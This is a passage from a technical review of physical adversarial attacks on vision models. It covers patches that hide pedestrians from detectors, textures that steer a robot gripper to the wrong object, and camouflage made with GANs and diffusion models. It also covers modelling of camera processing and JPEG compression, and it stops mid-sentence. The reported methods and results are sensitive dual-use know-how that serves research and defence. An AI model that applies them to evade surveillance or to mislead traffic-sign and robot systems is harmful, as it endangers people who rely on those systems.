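A pattern with only coarse detail may be less effective at close range than it could be, because a nearby camera can record finer detail. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, observe that patterns for hiding pedestrians usually become less effective at medium and long distances. They attribute this partly to simulations that don't accurately reproduce how distant patterns look in photographs. They also found that the losses for different distances conflict, so improving the pattern at one distance can make it worse at another.

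Their Full Distance Attack addresses each problem. It simulates the effects of the atmosphere, the camera and image sharpening on a distant pattern, and it uses the pattern's overall layout for long distances and its finer texture for short ones. They report success in physical tests against several detectors, including YOLOv5 and Mask R-CNN.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by time instead. The attack targeted a neural network that steers a robot's gripper using a camera on its wrist. The gripper was supposed to reach a soup can, and the attackers designed a texture for a mustard bottle to draw the gripper to the bottle. The loss rewarded movements that pointed the gripper at the bottle and brought it closer. Another term in the loss shifted the image regions that most influenced the network from the can to the bottle.

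As the gripper moves, its distance from the bottle changes. Lee and colleagues begin the optimisation with distant views, where only coarse patterns are visible, and gradually move to close ones, where fine detail can be added. They sample starting distances from a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed range and has its mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the way along that range. The first of five stages uses $\alpha = 13.48$ and $\beta = 2.39$, and the last swaps the two values. On a range of 25 to 80 cm, this lowers the average starting distance from about 72 cm to 33 cm.

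They compared this schedule with the reverse order and with sampling all distances throughout. An attack succeeded if the gripper went to the bottle, and each figure comes from 500 simulated attempts.

| Starting distance | Near to far | All distances throughout | Far to near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 54.4% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| 36–47 cm | 59.2% | 69.2% | 76.6% |
| 47–58 cm | 67.4% | 73.8% | 82.2% |
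| 58–69 cm | 64.8% | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| 69–80 cm | 89.4% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Average | 67.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |

Working from far to near gave the best result at every distance. In the reverse order, the later distant views blurred the fine detail that the optimiser had already found. The average gain of 6.6 points over mixed sampling is too large to be chance alone, but Lee and colleagues report no repeated optimisations, so some of it could come from a lucky texture. For comparison, the term that shifted the network's focus added 2.3 points.

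Optimising the texture to draw the gripper to the bottle mattered far more than the schedule. When Lee and colleagues optimised a texture only to disrupt the robot's movements, the robot failed to reach the can in just 15.2% of attempts. The failure rate was low because the robot recovered once the bottle left the camera's view.

The attack also worked on a real robot, with textures that Lee and colleagues had optimised in simulation under random lighting. They tested a cube and a cylinder in two settings, with 30 trials each. An attempt counted as a success if the gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object and no other object was closer.

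| Robot's intended target | Adversarial object | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% |

The success rate fell by about 22 percentage points with the second target, though Lee and colleagues call the loss slight. They attribute it to lighting, shadows and print quality. Under changing light from a monitor, the success rate fell further, to between 33% and 37%. They did not try the other two schedules on the real robot, so the evidence that working from far to near helps comes only from simulation.

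### Reading results across distances

Lee and colleagues' attack was strongest when the robot started furthest away, whereas the rooftop decal nearly stopped working at long range. But the robot moves closer after it starts, so a longer starting distance also gives the attack more views and more time.

Attacks that hide an object have a different complication, because detectors miss more objects at longer distances even without an attack. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away from the camera. The researchers counted a failure if the detector gave the wrong class, a confidence of 0.5 or less, or a badly placed box. In good light, the detectors were reliable across their normal range without the attack, but their confidence fell steadily with distance when the person wore the pattern. In poor light, they lost 2 to 5 metres of reliable range even without the attack,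 so a miss near the limit of that range may have little to do with the pattern.

Tests at short range avoid this problem but don't show whether a patch works at long distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle and found its patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper describes the patch as robust to changes in distance, but this result is little evidence of how it would perform against a camera across a street.

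## Making a perturbation look like an ordinary pattern

Smooth, printable patches often still have vivid colours and strange shapes, which a passer-by may notice before the attack has any effect. Wei and colleagues describe physical attacks as a trilemma because attackers want a patch that works, keeps working as conditions change and escapes human notice, but usually have to compromise.

Limiting how much each pixel can change may hide a digital perturbation, but a printed one often needs changes too large to hide. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried to make a classifier label a printed wood pattern as a street sign. An ordinary iterative attack succeeded only when pixels could change by up to 128 levels out of 255, the highest limit they tried. A second attack, on a jersey, failed even at that limit.

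An appearance constraint instead requires the result to resemble something people expect to see. Rust might change a sign's pixels by 100 levels and still look normal.

### Borrowing the style of a photograph

Duan and colleagues' method, AdvCam, uses style transfer, which redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another. The attacker chooses a region of the object and a reference picture, such as a photograph of stains, and then adjusts the pixels in that region to minimise

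$$L = L_{style} + L_{content} + L_{smooth} + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The style term compares the two pictures inside a neural network. Each channel of a network layer responds to a certain kind of pattern. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

and $L_{style}$ is the squared difference between the matrices of the altered image and the reference, summed over layers. Suppose one channel responds to a rusty colour and another to rough edges. If both respond with a value of 1 at the same two positions, their entry is 2, wherever those positions are. If they respond at different positions, it is 0. The style term therefore controls which colours and textures occur together but not where they occur, and the optimiser can arrange them to fool the classifier.

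The content term penalises differences between the deeper-layer features of the altered object and those of the original, which helps keep a sign recognisable. Attackers can drop this term if the region is blank. The smoothness term is a form of total variation. For a targeted attack, $L_{adv}$ rewards a high probability for the target class and a low one for the true class. Gradients pass through the classifier and the style network directly to the pixels, and a mask keeps the image outside the chosen region unchanged.

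For physical attacks, Duan and colleagues add random backgrounds, rotations, size changes and colour shifts. Their formula optimises for the worst case instead of the average.

In a digital test, they compared AdvCam with a pixel-limited attack and an unrestricted patch on 150 ImageNet photographs, each with a chosen target class. They then showed the images from successful attacks to 130 people online, one at a time, and asked whether each was "natural and realistic".

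| Attack | Successes out of 150 | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, limit of 16 levels | 132 | 77.3% |
| Unrestricted patch | 101 | 19.0% |
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% |

AdvCam appears both stronger and more natural than the patch, but it could alter the whole object region, while the patch had to fit in a circle inside it. In Duan and colleagues' tests, enlarging the region raised the success rate by up to 40%. They also increased $\lambda$ in steps for each image until AdvCam succeeded. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much the style constraint weakens the attack.

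In the physical tests, they photographed each print 20 times from various angles and distances. They show successful examples, including a street sign with painted-on stains that the classifier labelled a barbershop, but give no success rates.

### Searching an image generator

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) already trained to produce realistic pictures. Its generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, into a picture. The method leaves the generator unchanged and searches for a $z$ whose picture, worn on a shirt, hides the wearer from a detector.

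At each step they generate the patch $P = G(z)$, paste it onto people in photographs and compute the detector's highest confidence in a person, plus a small total-variation penalty. The gradient passes back through the detector to the patch, then through the generator:

$$\nabla_z L = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_P L$$

The Jacobian $J_G$ lists how strongly each patch pixel responds to each latent number. With the generator BigGAN, 120 latent numbers control 49,152 colour values, so the optimiser can change the patch only in ways the generator can produce.

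The generator can still produce unrealistic pictures if $z$ lies far from the values used in training. Hu and colleagues therefore clip every component of $z$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. They usually set $\tau$ to 50, which is a very loose limit because the training values came from a standard normal distribution and rarely exceeded 4.

They compared their dog pictures with the unconstrained patch by Thys and colleagues. The figures are average precision (AP) on digital images, where 100% means the patch had no effect and a lower value means a stronger attack.

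| Detector | Generated patch | Unconstrained patch | Plain grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1% | 2.1% | 72.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.9% | 22.5% | 74.2% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.0% | 8.7% | 67.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.6% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% | 3.3% | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% |

The unconstrained patch was stronger in every comparison, even though Thys and colleagues had optimised it only on YOLOv2, while Hu and colleagues generated a new patch for each detector. The subject of the picture also affected the attack's strength. On YOLOv4-tiny, a peacock patch gave an AP of 25.2%, and cartoon-face patches from another generator gave 34% to 40%.

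Hu and colleagues consider some loss of effectiveness inevitable when a patch has to look natural. Detectors learn from huge numbers of ordinary photographs to ignore natural variation, so making a patch look natural rules out many of the patterns that disrupt them most. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes flower patches, called TnT, with up to three times the success rate of an earlier patch attack on image classifiers. This seems to be a counterexample, but the comparison is between two complete methods, so the difference may not come from the flowers.

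The generator also worked badly with EOT. Hu and colleagues tested six transformations separately, and in five cases optimising with a transformation made the patch weaker under that same transformation. Only in-plane rotation helped, lowering AP from 13.4% to 10.2%. Under all the transformations together, AP was 60.4% with EOT and 63.4% without it, so the attack had little effect either way. The researchers suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the transformations.

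The printed shirt still worked in an easier test, in which the wearer stood about two metres from the camera and moved only a step in any direction. YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer in 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors, compared with 100% in an ordinary shirt. Hu and colleagues did not report the same test with an unconstrained patch.

### From GANs to diffusion models

Later attacks replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) gives the reason as better and more varied pictures, since GANs can end up producing only a few kinds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPatch*, let the attacker start from a chosen picture:

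1. Choose a picture, such as a colourful cat, and replace its background with a plain colour.
2. Compress it with the model's encoder, then run the diffusion process in reverse for 25 of its 50 steps. This gives a partly noisy version, $z$.
3. Tune the model's settings for an empty text prompt so that removing the noise from $z$ recreates the picture.
4. Add a change $\delta$ to $z$, remove the noise, decode the result, and paste the cat onto people in photographs.
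5. Adjust $\delta$ to lower the detector's confidence, clip each of its values to between −0.5 and 0.5, and return to step 4.

The clipping and starting halfway through the 50 steps both keep the patch close to the original picture. When Wang and colleagues used all 50 steps, small changes grew until the picture lost its meaning.

Computing the exact gradient through 25 runs of the denoising network takes too much memory. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the network's noise predictions as constants. Each step then only multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t}$, where $\alpha_t$ describes how much of the picture remains at noise level $t$ and $\alpha_0 = 1$. Over all the steps, the factors combine to

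$$\prod_{t=1}^{T/2} \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_{T/2}}}$$

The gradient for $z$ is therefore the gradient at the decoder's input multiplied by a constant. The denoising network still shapes the patch, but the gradient leaves out how the network would respond to a change in $z$. Xu and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they left the printer out of their gradient.

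Wang and colleagues report these digital success rates for hiding people from YOLOv4-tiny:

| Patch | Optimised on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPatch | YOLOv4-tiny | 79.1% |
| Hu and colleagues' generated patch | YOLOv4-tiny | 78.9% |
| Thys and colleagues' unconstrained patch | YOLOv2 | 69.0% |
| Original picture, not optimised | – | 36.9% |
| Plain grey patch | – | 30.0% |

They present the first figure as a 10.1-point improvement over the unconstrained patch, but only DiffPatch was optimised on the detector used in the test. When they optimised DiffPatch on ten other detectors, nine of the patches scored below 69.0% on YOLOv4-tiny. The generated patch also beats the unconstrained one here, whereas Hu and colleagues found the reverse on the same detector, so the ranking evidently depends on the test set-up and the measure of success.

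Making a patch look natural may weaken it more when the target detector is unfamiliar. T-SEA, an unconstrained patch designed to work across detectors, reached 56.8% on YOLOv4-tiny and 62.1% on the newer YOLOv12s. The DiffPatch patch for YOLOv4-tiny reached only 21.0% on YOLOv12s. Some of that gap must come from T-SEA's transfer techniques.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes another method, AdvART, as producing highly effective patches that resemble paintings. In Wang and colleagues' test, AdvART reached 33.9% on YOLOv4-tiny, slightly less than the unoptimised picture.

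Wang and colleagues also printed nine designs on T-shirts and collected 1,131 photographs of people wearing them. They report that the shirts evaded the detector YOLOv5s, but they don't describe a matching set of shirts printed with the original pictures.

### Keeping to a fixed design

An attacker can also build the patch from a familiar design. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* uses a penalty to blend its patch with clothing, but acknowledges that the result could look more natural and suggests disguising patches as common patterns. Camouflage is an obvious choice. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes the clothes produced by one camouflage attack, AdvCaT, as both adversarial and natural-looking.

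A camouflage pattern consists of irregular shapes in a few colours. As with any fixed palette, switching a shape from olive to brown gives no useful gradient. One solution is to give each shape a score $s_k$ for every colour $c_k$, as Shrestha and colleagues did, but show a blend during the optimisation:

$$c = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\theta)}$$

If olive, brown and tan have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then $\theta = 1$ gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. At $\theta = 0.25$, olive's weight rises to 98%. Gradually lowering $\theta$ allows the optimiser to compare colours early on and settle on one by the end. A fixed design probably weakens the attack, and this seems to have happened with their decal, which had to resemble a cargo marking.

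In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the perturbation's location to a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, because drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and the ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side.

Here the optimiser adjusts the weights of a network that draws the ring. The network receives random noise, the ring's shape, the original image and a sample of the texture inside the ring, and outputs a correction to that texture. The gradient passes from the classifier through four random views of the sign to the drawn ring, and then to the network's weights.

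Several penalties make the ring match its surroundings. One applies if its average colour differs from the background's by more than 12 units in LAB. Others compare Gram matrices and spatial frequencies, but they take full effect only once the colours are close:

$$g(\Delta E) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-4(12 - \Delta E))}$$

These texture penalties have almost no weight at a colour difference $\Delta E$ of 14 and nearly full weight at 10. The threshold is lenient, since Ji and colleagues themselves classify differences of 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable. Light and dark areas can also cancel out because the colour penalty uses an average.

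On digital images, the attack's best success rate over 100 rounds of training ranged from 80.1% to 92.0% across four classifiers, counting any wrong label as a success. The ring did better than an unrestricted square patch, but the square covered 3.5% of the image and the ring may have covered more than twice as much. Ji and colleagues did not test the same ring without the colour and texture penalties. Widening the ring strengthened the attack but hid more of the sign.

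They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, at angles of up to 15° from centre. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the classifier it was designed for and 43.3% to 51.7% on the other three. They printed whole signs, so the test doesn't show how well a separate ring would work if someone stuck it slightly off-centre on a real sign.

### Measuring naturalness

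Asking people is the most direct way to measure how ordinary a perturbation looks, but their answers depend on the question and on which images they compare. Duan and colleagues included no unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how close 80.7% is to the rating a normal picture would get. AdvCam's lead of 3.4 points over the pixel-limited attack could also be due to chance, since each figure has a reported error of about 1.5 points.

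Hu and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each. In the one that included real pictures, all 24 people called a photograph of a dog natural, and 15 said the same of a generated patch. In the other, 16 people chose one of the generated patches as natural, and two chose a patch by Thys and colleagues.

Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether each image was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of images from an earlier diffusion-based attack and 19.0% from Shaar and colleagues' method, which also uses an image generator. For two attacks that work directly on pixels, the figures were 11.5% and 19.2%, far below the 77.3% for Duan and colleagues' pixel-limited attack. Both the attacks and the questions differed, and people looking for signs of editing will probably notice more.

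None of these studies tested whether people notice a patch in the street. A realistic image of a dog may go unnoticed on a T-shirt but stand out on a stop sign. Ji and colleagues make a similar point about patches that look natural by themselves but don't match the sign around them.

Automatic scores don't need volunteers, but they can be misleading. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas in two images and averages the results, with 1 meaning identical. Ji and colleagues' discreet ring scored 0.929, lower than the conspicuous square patch at 0.959. If a patch covers 3.5% of an image and scores zero there, the average is still 0.965 when the rest is unchanged. The score therefore depends heavily on how much of the image has changed, and Ji and colleagues report no human ratings to check it against.

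Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the original picture, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare the patch with that description. Running DiffPatch a second time on its own output raised its success rate on YOLOv4-tiny from 75.5% to 79.1% and lowered the CLIP score from 77.6% to 69.4%. This fits the expected trade-off between attack success and natural appearance, but the score may miss some distortion, since a distorted cat could still match a description of a cat.

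### Do generated patches survive printing better?

Image generators tend to produce smooth pictures, which blur should change less. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) claims that patterns resembling objects survive physical imaging better.

In digital tests, Shaar and colleagues' perturbations were more concentrated in low frequencies than those of the other attacks they measured. Against five defences, several of which try to clean the image, their average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the best alternative. The researchers acknowledge that the generator may rule out some effective perturbations, especially those that need fine detail.

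Hu and colleagues' results suggest that smoothness helps a patch withstand only some changes. Blurring their generated patch raised the detector's AP only from 8.7% to 12.9%, but shifting the patch raised it to 30.2% and partly covering it raised it to 34.9%. They did not run these tests on an unconstrained patch, and their total-variation penalty also encouraged smoothness, so it is unknown how much the generator itself helped the patch survive blur.

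## Modelling sensor noise, camera processing and compression

A print-and-capture network models the printer, the light and the camera together. An attacker can also model the camera separately, one stage at a time, to vary a single stage or prepare for different makes of camera. The optimiser then needs a gradient through every stage, or a reasonable substitute where a stage has none.

### From photons to a file

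A camera sensor is a grid of cells that each count the photons arriving during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures give slightly different counts. This photon noise follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The electronics then add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and equally strong in bright and dark areas. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination to give AI-generated images the noise of real photographs.

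An image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw readings into a finished picture. These are the usual stages, although their order varies between cameras:

| Stage | What happens | Usable gradient? | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | Random variation in each count | No, because counts are whole numbers | Gaussian noise with the same variance |
| Read noise | Random error from the electronics | Yes | None needed |
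| Colour-filter mosaic | Each cell records only red, green or blue | Yes, for the recorded colour | None needed |
| Demosaicing | Software estimates the two missing colours | Yes, for simple interpolation | Bilinear interpolation or a trained network |
| White balance | Each colour channel is multiplied by a gain | Yes, if the gains are fixed | Recorded or random gains |
| Denoising | Similar neighbouring pixels are averaged | Yes, for standard filters | A standard filter or a trained network |
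| Tone curve | Shadows become brighter and highlights flatter | Yes, except where values reach the maximum | A smooth curve |
| Sharpening | Differences between neighbouring pixels grow | Yes | A fixed filter |
| JPEG or video compression | Fine detail is rounded | No | Smooth or "straight-through" rounding |

White balance has a simple gradient only if the gains don't depend on the image. *Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2018) applies the gains recorded with each shot and replaces the later stages with a neural network. A phone usually estimates the gains from the scene, so a large, colourful patch can change the gains applied to it.

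The zero gradient in overexposed areas doesn't need to be replaced. If part of a print is too bright for the sensor, the image file contains the maximum value whatever the perturbation was, and a substitute gradient would push the optimiser towards detail that the camera can't record.

Sharpening can strengthen a perturbation. Cheng and colleagues use a filter that multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four nearest neighbours. A pixel 10 levels brighter than a uniform background becomes 50 levels brighter, and its four neighbours become 10 levels darker. Cheng and colleagues then apply an adjustable blur to set the overall strength.

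These formulas are of limited use for commercial image signal processors, because manufacturers rarely publish the details of their internal processing. An attacker can still feed images into a processor and train a network to reproduce its outputs.

### Noise in bright and dark areas

Athalye and colleagues added Gaussian noise of the same strength to every part of the finished image. Real sensor noise depends on brightness. If a cell collects $x$ electrons on average (each one released by a photon) and the read noise has a standard deviation of $r$, a good approximation to the reading is

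$$y = x + \sqrt{x + r^2}\; z$$

where $z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose a full cell holds 10,000 electrons, the read noise is 5 electrons, and a printed pattern changes the light by 10%. The last column shows the predictions of a constant noise model matched to a mid-tone of 2,500 electrons, where the standard deviation is about 50 electrons.

| Area | Electrons | Change due to the pattern | Noise | Pattern ÷ noise | Pattern ÷ constant noise |
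|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bright | 8,100 | 810 | 90.1 | 9.0 | 16 |

A noise model with constant variance overestimates noise in dark areas of an image and underestimates it in bright ones. An attacker who applied it to raw sensor readings might put too little of the adversarial pattern in the shadows.

The error is much smaller in a finished image because the tone curve stretches the shadows. A standard curve, which raises each value to the power 1/2.2, brings the noise in this example to about 1.6 levels out of 255 in the dark area and 1.2 in the bright one. A single noise value for both areas is then a fair approximation, and the 25 levels at the top of Athalye and colleagues' range would cover a far noisier camera.

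Their noise model also treats every pixel's noise as independent, but demosaicing and denoising spread noise across neighbouring pixels and colour channels, as Zhao and colleagues point out. This correlation matters when software shrinks the image before passing it to the target model. Averaging 16 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter, but barely reduces a blotch of noise four pixels wide.

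Brightness-dependent noise makes almost no difference to the gradient. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $1 + z/(2\sqrt{x + r^2})$, which at 100 electrons is usually within 5% of 1. The noise does change the image on which the optimiser computes the loss.

### A perturbation fitted to one camera

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested whether a perturbation computed for one image signal processor (ISP) would work with another. They displayed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a 4K monitor and captured them with a camera on a tripod, keeping the raw files. They then added perturbations to the raw files digitally, passed them through an ISP, and classified the results with a ResNet-101.

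Two of the four ISPs were commercial chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71, with no accessible gradient. The other two were simple and differentiable. One only demosaiced the image, while the other followed demosaicing with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour to remove noise.

To attack a chip, the researchers trained a differentiable copy of it, which they call a proxy:

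1. Pass raw files through the chip and record the finished images.
2. Train a network to turn the same raw files into the same images. Its first layer is bilinear demosaicing.
3. Compute perturbations of various sizes against this network, for the images that the attack will use.
4. Pass the perturbed files through the real chip and retrain the network on the results.
5. Compute the final perturbations with the retrained network.

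Steps 3 and 4 were needed because the first network often gave poor gradients, even though its images looked right. A network can match a chip closely on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to the small, unusual changes an attack makes.

In the table, the figures where the two ISPs match show how often the classifier chose the attacker's class. The other figures show how often it gave any wrong answer when the same perturbed file went through a different ISP.

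| Perturbation computed for | Movidius | ARM | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| ARM | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

Most perturbations lost much of their effect on a different ISP, even though an untargeted error is easier to cause than a targeted one. The two simple ISPs differ only in the bilateral filter, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of denoising. Perturbations computed with the filter worked 94.3% of the time on the ISP without it, but those computed without the filter worked only 40.4% of the time on the ISP that had it. An attacker who doesn't know whether a camera removes noise would therefore do better to assume that it does.

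Phan and colleagues also made perturbations that worked on one ISP and left the others alone. They minimised

$$L(f(x+\delta), t) + \sum_i L(f_i(x+\delta), f_i(x))$$

where $f$ is the classifier combined with the targeted ISP, $f_i$ the same classifier with each of the other ISPs, $t$ the attacker's class and $L$ the cross-entropy. The first term pushes the targeted camera's answer towards $t$, and the sum keeps the other cameras' answers where they were. Success on the targeted ISP stayed between 92.2% and 98.2%, while transfer fell to under 5% in every case. Under a stricter test, which also required the other cameras' confidence to stay nearly the same, the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time.

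This shows that a faint perturbation can depend heavily on one ISP. It is weaker evidence about printed patches, because these perturbations were added to the raw file after capture and never passed through a lens or sensor. Each was also designed for a single image.

A second experiment did include the lens. The researchers photographed altered images on a monitor through two different lenses, with the same ARM chip behind both. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the intended lens and transferred to the other less than 10% of the time. The perturbation limit was 0.08, or about 20 levels out of 255 if colours run from 0 to 1, because the lens and sensor weakened the pattern. The perturbations had distinct frequency patterns, which the researchers attribute to differences in how well each lens transmits fine detail. The objective again penalised any effect through the second lens,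 so the low transfer rate measures what an attacker can achieve deliberately, not how often an ordinary perturbation fails on a new lens.

### Patches for unknown cameras

Most attackers would want a patch that works with cameras they have never tested. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) included a differentiable ISP when optimising a patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv5. They trained the ISP network on 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source camera simulator. The network takes six adjustable settings, $\Theta$, which control colour, tone and denoising.

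Random settings at every step would amount to ordinary EOT. Wei and colleagues instead look for the settings under which the patch does worst:

$$\max_P \; \min_\Theta \; L\big(g(\text{image with } f_{ISP}(P; \Theta) \text{ pasted in})\big)$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $g$ is the detector and $L$ is the detector's error. The algorithm alternates between 20 rounds of improving the patch with the settings fixed and 20 rounds of changing the settings to help the detector. Wang and colleagues used similar worst-case reasoning when they learned weights for groups of transformations, but this algorithm can vary the settings continuously.

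For the physical test, one person carried a printed patch and another stood nearby without one. The researchers took 20 photographs of each patch with each of six cameras, over four sessions. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the person with the patch.

| Camera | Thys and colleagues' patch | No ISP model | Random ISP settings | Worst-case ISP settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony α7R4 | 20% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
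| Canon DS126231 | 35% | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| iPhone 15 | 0% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Redmi K20 | 10% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| Huawei P50 | 20% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Samsung S22 | 20% | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| Average | 17.5% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |

In physical tests, randomising the ISP settings made no difference on average, while searching for the worst settings added about 26 points. In digital tests, random settings did lower the detector's average precision, from 52.8% to 45.5%, and worst-case settings lowered it further, to 37.7%. Each physical figure comes from 20 photographs of one patch, so the differences between individual cameras could easily be chance. The average gain is too large to be chance alone, although some of it could come from a patch that happened to work well.

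The gain may not have come from modelling cameras, because worst-case changes in colour and tone would also prepare a patch for errors in printing and lighting. The algorithm also passed only the patch through the ISP network and then pasted it into a finished photograph, whereas a real camera processes the whole scene together.

The paper's digital results don't fit its description of camera processing as inherently weakening attacks. The detector missed more people with the added processing than without it in 35 of 36 comparisons, which covered nine patches, including one of random noise, and four ISP settings. Some of that increase occurred because the processing made people slightly harder to detect in general. Even with the random-noise patch, misses rose from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%.

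At least one other physical attack has since used a differentiable ISP. Zhao and colleagues mention ProjAttacker, which optimises projected patterns through a simulated ISP. This does not seem to have become standard for patches, since *AdvScene* (2026) lists only geometric and brightness changes as the transformations that patch attacks commonly sample.

### Optimising through JPEG

A camera or phone usually saves the finished picture as a JPEG. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and often halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform, which Sharma and colleagues used to isolate low frequencies, turns each block into 64 coefficients. The encoder divides each coefficient $c$ by a step size $q$ and rounds it, and software that opens the file multiplies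 it back:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q)$$

Finally, the encoder packs the rounded numbers into a smaller file. This step loses no information, so *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021), which trains a network to convert raw files to JPEGs and back, leaves it out of its simulation.

Fine patterns get larger steps than coarse ones, and lower quality settings enlarge all the steps. The next table shows what happens to a coefficient of 24, which corresponds to a brightness pattern of a few levels. It uses the example step sizes from the JPEG standard, scaled in the usual way.

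| Quality | Step, slow horizontal change | Result | Step, finest pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 99 | 0 |
| 75 | 6 | 24 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 2 | 24 | 20 | 20 |

The coarse pattern survives at all three settings, while the finest survives only at quality 90. Both coefficients belong to an otherwise plain block. In a textured block, the encoder rounds the sum of the image and the perturbation, so a small perturbation sometimes makes a coefficient round to the next step and has a larger effect than it would without compression.

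Colour conversion and the cosine transform are matrix multiplications, and reducing the colour resolution is a form of averaging, so all three have ordinary gradients, as *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains. The obstacle is rounding, which, like snapping a colour to a palette, has zero gradient almost everywhere because a small change to $c/q$ usually leaves the rounded number the same.

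Researchers have several ways around this. For $c/q = 2.3$, they give:

| Method | Value passed on | Slope used for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | 2 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 2 | 1 |
| Cubic | 2.027 | 0.27 |
| Single sine wave | 2.149 | 1.31 |
| Random noise | between 1.8 and 2.8 | 1 |

The straight-through method is the shortcut that Xu and colleagues used for a whole printer and camera, applied only to the rounding. The cubic method replaces rounding with $\text{round}(u) + (u - \text{round}(u))^3$, where $u = c/q$. Its largest error is 0.125 of a step, according to *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023). *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) uses a sine wave, which in its simplest form gives $u - \sin(2\pi u)/2\pi$. The last method, which *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes among its baselines, replaces the rounding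 error with random noise one step wide.

Sitawarin and colleagues used the cubic formula for both the loss and the gradient when they attacked randomised defences. This makes the loss slightly wrong, but the gradient is that of the function the optimiser evaluates. The straight-through method gives the correct loss, but its gradient is that of a different function.

The methods also treat fine detail differently. In a typical photograph, coarse coefficients are large and fall anywhere between two whole numbers, where the cubic's average slope is 0.25. Most fine coefficients lie close to zero, where its slope almost vanishes, so the cubic formula steers the perturbation towards coarse patterns. The straight-through method passes back the same slope for both. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which perturbs photographs to stop image generators from imitating the people in them, attributes the shift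 of its perturbation into low and middle frequencies to its straight-through layer. Because that layer's slopes are the same at every frequency, the shift must come from computing the loss on the compressed image, where fine changes have no effect until they add up to half a step.

Tests at different compression levels have mostly used digital files. *TAFIM* (2021) perturbs face photographs so that face-manipulation software produces a blank white image. The paper shows examples in which the perturbation survives heavy compression, at a level labelled C-30, followed by a second round at C-80. The test involved no printer or camera, so it provides little evidence about patches.

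Wei and colleagues did apply JPEG compression to physical photographs, as a possible defence against their patches. It had a surprising effect:

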